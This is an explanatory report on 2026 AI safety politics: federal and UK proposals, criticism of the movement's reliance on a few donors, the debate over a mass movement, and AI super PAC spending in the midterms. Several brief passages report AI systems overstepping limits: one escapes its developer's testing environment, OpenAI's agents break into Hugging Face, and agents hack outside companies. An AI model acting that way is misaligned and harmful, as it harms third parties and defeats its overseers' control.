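Two days after Trump's order, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan wrote that Mythos had persuaded her to join him. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the White House was still sceptical of strict requirements for companies.

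The draft would have combined California's disclosure rules with outside audits and given CAISI $100 million a year to oversee them. In return, it would have pre-empted state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years. Bullock called it the best federal proposal so far but opposed it because no one could tell how many state laws a court would strike down under that phrase. He thought most safety advocates would accept the bill if it replaced only the three state laws on catastrophic risk.

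The sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, credited "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving the bill. Another co-sponsor, Republican Erin Houchin, mentioned an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

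The changes between the two versions are a fair test of what advocates could obtain:

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| State laws it would displace | Laws on developing any AI model | Mainly laws on catastrophic risk |
| How long | Three years | No end date |
| Government power to halt a dangerous model | Unclear | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Weak | No channel for reporting violations |

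Advocates won their main demand, a narrower pre-emption clause, but lost the time limit. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomes some of the revisions but objects that state laws would lapse at once while the federal audits would take years to set up. ARI also objects to letting the developer make the first decision about releasing a risky model.

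The bill also has support outside the safety movement. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, likes that it licenses private organisations to check companies' plans instead of writing technical standards into law. Capitol Releases quotes an endorsement from Fathom, a non-profit that promoted a similar scheme in California the year before. An idea from a small specialist group appears to have reached a federal bill within about a year, but it has not become law.

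The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where it remained in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. John Thune, the Republican Senate leader, was negotiating a separate bill with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the Senate bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe ones, and override state laws. The negotiators had not published a text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

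A power to block models would go well beyond California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed as too crude two years earlier. The advocates have therefore made progress in shaping the agenda. But Congress often discusses ambitious bills that it does not pass, and the more federal regulation it offers, the more state law it seems to want to override in exchange.

### Anthropic writes a bill

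On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The company said the bill reflected proposals it had advocated openly since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Those thresholds come from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks that companies must plan for and disclose, but the draft used them to limit what the government could do. The advocates' wording had therefore helped to produce a draft that many of them disliked.

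*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) sets out critics' objections to the draft bill. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, and the court would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators, who would not need a licence. The court would have to consider the harm to the company and its users from blocking the model, but would not be told to consider the harm of leaving it available. The draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that it might make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now.

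Anthropic had some reason to want a court involved. The administration had forced one of its models off the market in June with little warning and no hearing, and a future government could abuse the power to block models by targeting companies it disliked. Hashim acknowledges that the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on security and on AI systems that do AI research. But a judge can protect a company from arbitrary treatment and still consider both sides of the risk.

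Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the pre-emption clause in the company's AI safety bill was "not precise enough". *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, within days of the leak, the company promised to revise the clause. That is an unusually quick result for a small group of critics. They had more leverage over Anthropic than they have over most companies, because its reputation and many of its staff depend on its being serious about safety. The quarrel also makes it harder to argue that the safety movement simply represents the companies its donors have invested in.

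By early December neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Senate negotiators' bill had become law.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree to a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

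- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The second and third aims closely match what advocates have sought in California and Congress. Their route to the prime minister is fairly well documented. Specialists helped to set up the AI Security Institute in 2023, and three years later it was helping to set the government's agenda. It briefed Burnham on the growing risks, he asked it to publish the letter, and it will draft international standards for the G20 to discuss.

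Burnham had heard similar warnings from elsewhere. He had spoken that weekend to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a recent cyberattack on the government department that pays benefits had apparently used AI tools. Any of these might have been enough to make him act.

The compact is still a proposal. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. This could delay British rules for a long time, because the G20 works by consensus. Activists had blamed objections from two G20 members, the United States and Russia, for the failure of the talks on autonomous weapons nine days earlier.

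## Has dependence on a few donors provoked a backlash against AI safety?

Opponents of AI regulation have exploited the AI safety movement's reliance on a few rich donors for much of its funding. Since 2025, senior members of the Trump administration have called the movement a propaganda campaign, a front for Anthropic and a threat to American values. But there is little evidence that these attacks have changed policy. Most of the officials behind them already opposed regulation, and public worry about AI appears to have grown despite the attacks.

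The critics make two main accusations. Some say donors manufactured the public's fear of AI. Others say the movement serves, or at least depends on, the companies it claims to want regulated.

### Did donors manufacture the worry?

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's chief adviser on AI, blamed Americans' distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) attributes the idea to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher on technology and culture who had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. She traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and later went to prison for fraud. By her count they had spent more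 than $1 billion, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest source. She concluded that the movement was top-down rather than grassroots.

Weiss-Blatt is largely right about where the money came from. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the movement, replied that it is "more fragmented and less sinister" than she and Sacks suggest. He also pointed out that a risk can't be dismissed just because rich people believe in it. Both replies are fair, although separate organisations can still depend on the same donor.

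Sacks went further and claimed that the money had changed public opinion. He cited a survey in which 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. But the same survey found similar pessimism in Canada (40 per cent) and the Netherlands (36 per cent), and a network focused on Washington and California is unlikely to have shaped Dutch opinion.

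The timing of public concern doesn't fit his claim very well either. The Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited.

| Year | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% |
| 2022 | 38% |
| 2023 | 52% |
| 2024 | 51% |
| 2025 | 50% |

Concern rose between December 2022 and August 2023, as ChatGPT spread. Two famous open letters that safety groups published that spring may also have contributed. One asked for a six-month pause, and the other compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. But donors had funded the movement for years before the rise, and concern then stayed flat for two years while their spending grew.

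The public's worries also differed from the donors'. Adelstein told Roytburg that most people feared cheating, bias and job losses. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, describes a randomised study in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Reading about human extinction did least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. This suggests that donors would have motivated more people by funding warnings about job losses.

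By September 2026 many more people took the risk of extinction from AI seriously. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The movement probably helped, since its donors had supported many of the people who made the argument familiar. But AI agents had also hacked outside companies that summer, and the heads of several leading AI companies had called for slower development, neither of which donors had arranged.

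### OpenAI looks for Musk's money

OpenAI had its own suspicions about who was paying its critics. In 2025 it sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. It did this as part of a lawsuit that Elon Musk had brought over the company's plan to become a more conventional business.

OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, a sponsor of California's SB 53. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to his home in August, while the legislature was still considering the bill. It asked for his private messages with legislators and others. OpenAI replied that it wanted to know whether Musk was funding or directing the groups it subpoenaed, and that Encode had supported Musk's side in court. Encode and the Midas Project, a small watchdog group that was also subpoenaed, said they had taken no money from Musk.

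OpenAI had some reason to look for a hidden donor, since Musk had funded AI safety work before, but it did not need Calvin's messages about a state bill to find out who funded Encode. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the subpoena made it hard for his group to get insurance, which shows how a rich company can hurt a small critic without winning in court. The legislature passed SB 53 anyway, and several people, including an OpenAI employee, publicly criticised the company.

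### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the most useful ways to do good. It dates from 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started a pledge to give at least 10 per cent of one's income to the most effective charities. Many members first concentrated on malaria and farm animals. Some, called longtermists, turned to AI because they came to think that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. Moskovitz and Tuna's giving follows much of this thinking, although Coefficient also employs many people from outside the movement.

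In September 2026, after several AI leaders had asked for a slowdown, the Trump administration began attacking the movement by name. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary there, called the push for AI safety part of a "pretty dystopian" ideology, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. The posts were part of a wider campaign of pro-AI memes, according to *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026).

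A memo by one of Trump's political advisers also circulated in the White House. It complained that effective altruists put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*). The memo named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, his sister Daniela, among the people who built the movement's network. Neither sibling identifies as an effective altruist.

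Very little of this criticism concerns whether AI is dangerous. Coefficient does fund animal welfare work, including work on shrimp, so opponents of an AI bill can attack the bill by mocking other work that its supporters' main donor funds. A movement with many donors would be less exposed to this tactic. The movement's membership is also easy to attack. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70 per cent of effective altruists were left-leaning, about 69 per cent were men and the average age was 32.

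The movement also has critics on the left. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in the left-wing New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) accuses Silicon Valley's elite of adopting the philosophy to justify hoarding wealth. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were "crazy".

Attempts to reach conservatives can also look deceptive when the usual donors seem to be connected to them. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* relays a charge by the writer Jordan Schachtel that people from the Center for AI Safety created Humans First, a group aimed at conservatives, as a sort of Trojan horse. A safety group with only progressive backers can seek conservative allies so that conservatives don't dismiss it as partisan, but its opponents can then call those allies a front.

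### Does the movement depend on AI companies?

The movement does have financial ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, used to run Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

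In 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. A large company can afford lawyers and auditors that a new competitor can't, so it may gain from strict rules. But the California and New York laws apply mostly to the largest developers, which limits how much these laws can hurt small ones.

Bass (2026), a critic writing on X, makes a similar argument about the nonprofits. By his figures, Moskovitz's foundation Good Ventures holds Anthropic shares that rose in value from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. He says the foundation's money supports METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the Tarbell Center, which helps journalists cover AI. In his view, both need Anthropic to succeed. Crozier (2026) makes much the same charge in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic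 allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally, but their spokesman would not name the nonprofit. If Bass is right about the amount, a law that cut Anthropic's value by a tenth would cost the foundation about $770 million, nearly twice what Coefficient spent on AI safety in 2025.

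Moskovitz has nevertheless called for a slowdown that would probably make his foundation poorer. On the day Anthropic went public, he said that it and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing", according to a New York Times article excerpted by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. People who run organisations seeking the foundation's grants may still be more careful than he is. Analysts at nuclear think tanks admitted to censoring themselves even though their donors rarely interfered.

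This dependence will probably grow. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5 per cent of its shares to charity and that its seven founders say they will give away 80 per cent of theirs. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, on 19 November 2026, but its value soon fell towards $1 trillion. The company's pledge alone would be worth $88 billion at the higher value and $50 billion at the lower one.

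In September, before the listing, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, discussed a forecast that Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion of new charitable assets by going public. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give away about $37 billion, four or five times what the Gates Foundation gives. Berger said that Coefficient, a favourite of Anthropic's executives, was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Much of the money will presumably go to health and other causes, but even a small share would be a large sum for AI safety.

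Conflicts of interest could do the most harm in the testing of AI models. When OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, to help analyse the breach. Redwood had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient in November 2025. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' share prices.

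The new wealth belongs to many people, so the movement may come to rely less on one couple. But if most of these donors made their money at Anthropic, the movement will rely more on one company. Donors could reduce the problem by selling their shares early and giving the money without conditions, although grantees would still be grateful to them.

### A safety group attacks Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI even as the company warns that such systems might escape human control. It also says the company has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for "self-serving regulation".

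Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, traces the complaint about pledges to February, when Anthropic dropped its commitments to unilaterally pause development if its models became too dangerous. Anthropic tells its critics that it wants to start a "race to the top" by showing that a careful company can succeed and making others compete on safety.

The statement is strong evidence against the idea that the whole movement works for Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety had itself taken millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. The signatories include the leaders of the Future of Life Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and several groups that want a pause in AI development. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that Anthropic "is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). More than 100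 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day of the listing.

But the split seems to follow the funding to some extent. The Future of Life Institute got most of its wealth from Buterin, and nobody from Coefficient, Redwood or METR is among the signatories named on the statement's website. Their absence may have innocent explanations. METR and Redwood need good relations with AI companies to study their models, and many safety researchers sincerely think that having a careful company at the front of the race is better than having none there. An outsider can't easily tell these reasons from financial ones, which is a drawback of the funding even if the money changes nobody's mind.

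The coalition would also struggle to agree on a law. It includes Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to develop AI as fast as possible, and advocates of open-source models, which many safety groups want to restrict. Officials who once met a fairly united group of AI safety experts now have to choose between factions.

### What makes an AI bill partisan?

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, give a useful account of how AI becomes a partisan issue, although they did not study donors. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 answered.

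| Legislators' views | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support a privacy law | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation to looser oversight | 67% | 38% |
| Risks of police use of AI outweigh benefits | 51% | 18% |
| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh benefits | 65% | 29% |

Legislators in both parties were worried about AI, and 65 per cent of all those surveyed thought it better to start regulating immediately than to wait. The legislators disagreed about how strict the rules should be and about uses such as policing, on which the parties already had positions.

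Case studies of laws in three states showed the same thing happening to bills. In 2019 an Idaho legislator proposed rules for software that predicts which defendants are safe to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software might be racially biased, and some Republicans objected. Supporters then argued that the public should be able to see how the software worked, and the amended bill passed unanimously. The bail industry, which loses business when courts release people without bail, had helped write the bill.

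In 2019, Illinois passed a law with bipartisan support that required employers to tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI set civil rights and consumer groups against the insurance industry and passed on a party-line vote. No academics testified on the bill. The next year, six academics supported a Colorado bill to restrict facial recognition, and it won some Republican votes.

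Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can trigger a partisan reaction:

- how supporters define the problem
- how strict the proposed rules are
- who speaks for and against them
- which existing policy area the bill belongs to

They also warn that early agreement on mild rules may be a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may accept a disclosure rule to prevent a stricter one, while Democrats see it as a first step.

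This evidence is limited because only about 2 per cent of the legislators replied and the case studies left out bills that failed, where party conflict may have been worst. If the pattern still holds, AI safety advocates start with two advantages, since catastrophic risk is not a partisan issue and both parties were willing to hear from academics. They lose the second advantage if Republicans come to see an expert witness as an employee of Moskovitz, one of the country's biggest Democratic donors, but the study did not test whether that happens.

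### Has any of this changed a policy?

Dependence on a few donors could hurt the movement by making its experts less credible, turning AI safety into one party's cause, or provoking its opponents to spend more. There are signs of all three, but much less evidence that any of them changed a law or a government decision.

The movement has lost some credibility. Berger admits that the label "effective altruism" "has a lot of baggage", and Anthropic's leaders avoid it. In December 2023 members of both parties on the House Science Committee criticised AI safety research as often self-referential and questioned government plans to fund it. But the government went ahead with its AI Safety Institute. Biden also signed his executive order two weeks after Politico's investigation of the donors' network in October 2023.

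The clearest government action accompanied by an attack on effective altruism targeted a company, Anthropic. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of using the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric" to pressure the military, and tried to bar military contractors from doing business with the company. The dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth would have objected to that refusal regardless of who had funded the company.

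Party polarisation is harder to judge. A month after Sacks attacked the "Doomer Industrial Complex", Trump signed the order Sacks had championed against state AI laws. No other policy is as close in time to the accusation, but the administration had for months wanted to weaken such laws. Trump had already repealed Biden's AI order, and in February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The accusation was probably an argument for a policy the administration had already chosen.

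Many Republicans did not follow them. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, turned against the 2025 moratorium on state laws after voting for it. The Texas state senator Angela Paxton organised opposition to it from the right. In June 2026, Trump himself signed an order on dangerous models. The attacks that September could still weaken Republican support for a federal law, as some people quoted by Forlini fear. Congress had not passed one by early December, though it had many other reasons not to.

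The movement's opponents have become much better funded. When technology investors and executives launched a super PAC called Leading the Future in August 2025, its leaders said that a "vast force" was trying to slow AI down. The coal industry similarly used Al Gore's advertising budget to raise money. But AI companies had a simpler reason to organise, because states had begun to pass laws they disliked. They would probably have fought those bills even if many small donors had funded the AI safety movement.

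The super PAC chose Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, as its first target. According to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Bores thought his opponents were "searching for a boogeyman". A few weeks later, Governor Hochul demanded a weaker version of his bill, so the threat of industry money may have influenced her. But California's law gave her an easy compromise to copy either way.

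## Does an expert movement need the public behind it?

AI safety advocates disagree about whether to build a mass movement. Supporters think legislators will not restrict a rich industry until many voters ask them to. Critics fear that a movement started by donors would look fake, and that its members' goals would soon differ from the experts'. The US midterm elections of November 2026 provide a partial test. Opponents of the AI industry did very well, but much of the anger at data centres was about electricity costs and pollution, which have little to do with whether an advanced model is safe.

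### The argument for a bigger movement

A government can easily drop a rule that hardly any voters would miss. In 2025 Social Change Lab, which researches protest, complained that most AI safety advocacy had been "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, which quotes the group's report, adds that the gains advocates made by working inside governments have been fragile. Trump repealed Biden's executive order, and the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay parts of its AI Act.

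Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the report, thinks AI campaigners could learn from the climate movement. Some climate groups try to change how the public thinks, while others protest, buy shares in energy companies or support green candidates. They can use such different tactics because they all want to limit warming. People worried about AI have no such shared aim. Hollywood writers have gone on strike over AI, residents have protested against data centres, and researchers have written about superintelligence, mostly without working together.

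*Where is the AI safety movement?*, a Social Change Lab article in Waging Nonviolence, lists five things a movement needs: shared grievances, a trigger event, leaders with a story to tell, resources and a political opening. It also notes that trigger events mostly amplify existing movements. This fits the European protests against GM crops, whose organisers had prepared for years before mad cow disease made people listen.

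Protests about AI safety itself have been small. In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to oppose the AI race. Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, has said that people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting".

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* proposes a coalition with people who have other complaints about AI. It cites a 2025 poll in which extinction was the lowest-ranked worry about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy of Humans First, which a conservative writer called a Trojan horse for AI safety, argues that safety advocates can never match the industry's money and need allies with voter support. He expects that if safety advocates stay out of politics, Congress will write its AI laws for the groups that take part.

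### The argument against building one

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Anton Leicht argued that trying to build a public movement for AI safety would probably do more harm than good. Politicians care about campaigners mainly as a sign of what other voters think. Suppose one in a hundred people who worry about AI joins a campaign. A politician who meets 5,000 members can then infer that 500,000 voters are worried. If paid organisers recruited most of those members, the politician can infer much less, and may start to doubt that the rest of the public cares.

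Leicht's example is the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws. He thinks senators took the opposition seriously because it looked genuine. If donors had spent the previous year organising the populist right, he thinks the moratorium's supporters could have discredited the opposition.

He also thinks AI safety is a poor subject for a mass movement because the policies it calls for keep changing. People join a movement to win something specific, and they may feel betrayed if its leaders change the demand. A movement founded to stop AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, would now have an unworkable goal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying, but AI campaigners have no such measure of progress, so members' other concerns, such as jobs or dislike of big companies, would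 tend to take over.

Laws can become outdated just as a movement's demands can. Leicht's other example of an unworkable demand is a rule for models trained with about 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. A movement could also campaign for a general aim and leave the details to specialists, although the 2009 climate campaign tried roughly that and failed.

Leicht would prefer many small organisations that each speak for a real group, such as artists worried about copyright. His model is Encode, a youth group that worked on laws against sexual images of children. Such groups are harder to dismiss as fronts, and a mistake by one would do less damage to the rest.

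His argument is stronger for lobbying than for elections. A senator may ignore a phone call that a donor paid to organise, but a vote counts the same whoever persuaded the voter. Public anger at AI companies grew quickly in 2026, and much of it came from local disputes that safety donors had not started.

### Do radicals help moderates?

A larger movement would also attract people willing to break the law. Researchers use the term "radical flank effect" for the help or harm that a movement's extreme wing does to its moderate wing. The extreme wing is supposed to help by making the moderates look more reasonable, as when one group smashes windows while another lobbies politely. It does harm if people conclude that the whole movement is dangerous.

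Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants first read about an activist group with either moderate or radical tactics and either moderate or radical aims, assigned at random. Then everyone read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it.

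| Average support for | First group used moderate tactics | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate animal rights group | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Moderate climate group | 69.3 | 73.2 |

The two experiments used different scales, but both gains were small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. The radical groups lost much more support than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group was 3.94 when it held peaceful marches and 2.99 when it blocked traffic and threw animal blood. Support for animal rights or climate policies in general did not change.

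The first group's radical aims had almost no effect on how people viewed the moderate group. People who read that the first group wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year were no more favourable to the moderate group than people who read about a 15-year plan. So a call to ban superintelligence may do little to make a testing law look moderate to the public, unless the people calling for the ban also behave in ways that shock others. Legislators and companies might react differently, but the experiments did not include them.

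Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favours contrast, because participants read about the two groups one after the other. They also warn that the benefit could shrink or reverse if opponents convince the public that the groups are the same.

Later studies partly support the result. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports similar experiments with 485 people in Britain and 455 in the United States. The moderates gained support in Britain, but the only clear effect in the United States was that the radicals lost support. Ostarek and colleagues studied a real protest in 2024. People who were aware of a protest by Just Stop Oil, a British group known for blocking roads, were more likely to support the moderate group Friends of the Earth, as one of the researchers explains in Big Issue. But the study did not randomly assign awareness of the protest, and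 Ostarek has also worked on Social Change Lab's case for an AI movement.

The effect of radical protest on the cause as a whole is less clear. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments in which tactics such as blocking traffic and damaging property reduced support for the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two more recent studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which such tactics hurt the activists but not the wider climate movement. Dasch and colleagues cite research outside the laboratory in which a Green party won fewer votes in places near environmental sabotage. Most of these studies were about climate or animal rights, and none were about AI.

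### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his bag that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about the risk of extinction from AI and reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum.

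PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence. Anyone can post in a public forum, so his messages there are weak evidence of a connection with the group. But opponents can still use them to link moderates with a violent man, as Simpson and colleagues warned. Leicht expected shared donors to make such links easier to draw.

Some moderates had already tried to distance themselves from talk of violence. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had appeared of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would want to shut the companies down.

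Transformer argues that a larger movement could make attacks less likely by giving frightened people something useful to do. It points out that decades of climate activism, much of it about the survival of civilisation, have produced little violence against oil executives. That is plausible, but a larger movement would also reach more people, and a single one of them could carry out an attack.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the attack changed public opinion. Trump still signed an order on dangerous models less than eight weeks later, and the industry's critics still won that autumn.

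### Who spent what on the midterms

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) describes the three camps whose super PACs spent heavily on AI in the midterms. One wanted light regulation, one wanted binding rules for the most advanced models, and the third, which Gage calls populist, mainly opposed the industry's power.

| Network | Main backers | Record in the general election |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Lost the three competitive races it chose, and won mostly in safe seats |
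| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Four Democrats won; one of five Republicans did |
| Guardrails Alliance (populist) | AI industry employees and teachers' unions | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together (populist) | Democratic donors | All six candidates it opposed lost |

The record for Public First covers only the candidates Gage names. Public First's largest corporate backer, Anthropic, is an AI company with an interest in how the government regulates its rivals.

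Published totals for the spending differ. Gage counts $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from the safety and populist groups together. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives $79 million across 68 seats. The two totals come from different trackers, which may not count the same committees. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) put the industry's side at over $29 million four days before the vote. That is more than Gage's later figure of $27.9 million, so those two counts must also cover different groups.

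White (2026), *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives a much larger figure of $250 million, but about $170 million of that came from the cryptocurrency industry. The remaining $80 million or so, for AI, agrees with Stan's total. Leading the Future has claimed to have raised $140 million, but it finished with just over $20 million unspent. The totals for direct spending on candidates exclude non-profits' spending on other political work.

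By Gage's figures, groups critical of the industry spent about $1.60 for every dollar spent by the other side. Few earlier campaigns against a rich industry could have outspent their opponents.

### One primary in New York

The two largest networks spent most of their money before the general election. By late October, Leading the Future and Public First had put $50.7 million into party primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). They spent $21.3 million of this, or 42 per cent, on a single candidate, Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and was seeking the Democratic nomination for Congress.

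Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores, the legislator the industry's network had chosen as its first target, lost in June even though his supporters had spent nearly twice as much. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not clearly gain a friendlier member of Congress.

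Leading the Future then became more cautious. It spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. A researcher at Public Citizen told him the companies had underestimated how much the public hated data centres. Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

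This retreat may be better evidence of the public's influence than the election results are, because the industry seems to have worried that its support would hurt its allies. However, giving money to candidates who are bound to win is also a normal way to buy goodwill. White reports that Fairshake, the largest cryptocurrency super PAC, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, which still allowed it to advertise a success rate of about 92 per cent.

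### Why the winning records prove little

The populist groups' record of 11 wins out of 11 is less remarkable than it looks. Both groups opposed the Ohio senator Jon Husted, so they had only ten different targets. Nine of these were Republicans, in a year when Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*) and gained more than 40 House seats.

Guardrails Alliance also started its campaign late. Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, announced it on 7 October, less than four weeks before the vote, when polls could already show which candidates were in trouble. If each of ten candidates had a 90 per cent chance of losing anyway, and the races were independent, the chance that all ten would lose is:

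0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If a group backs ten candidates who each have an 80 per cent chance of winning, and the races are independent, the chance that all ten win is about 0.11. In a wave election the results tend to move together, which makes ten wins more likely. A group could therefore get a perfect record without changing any result.

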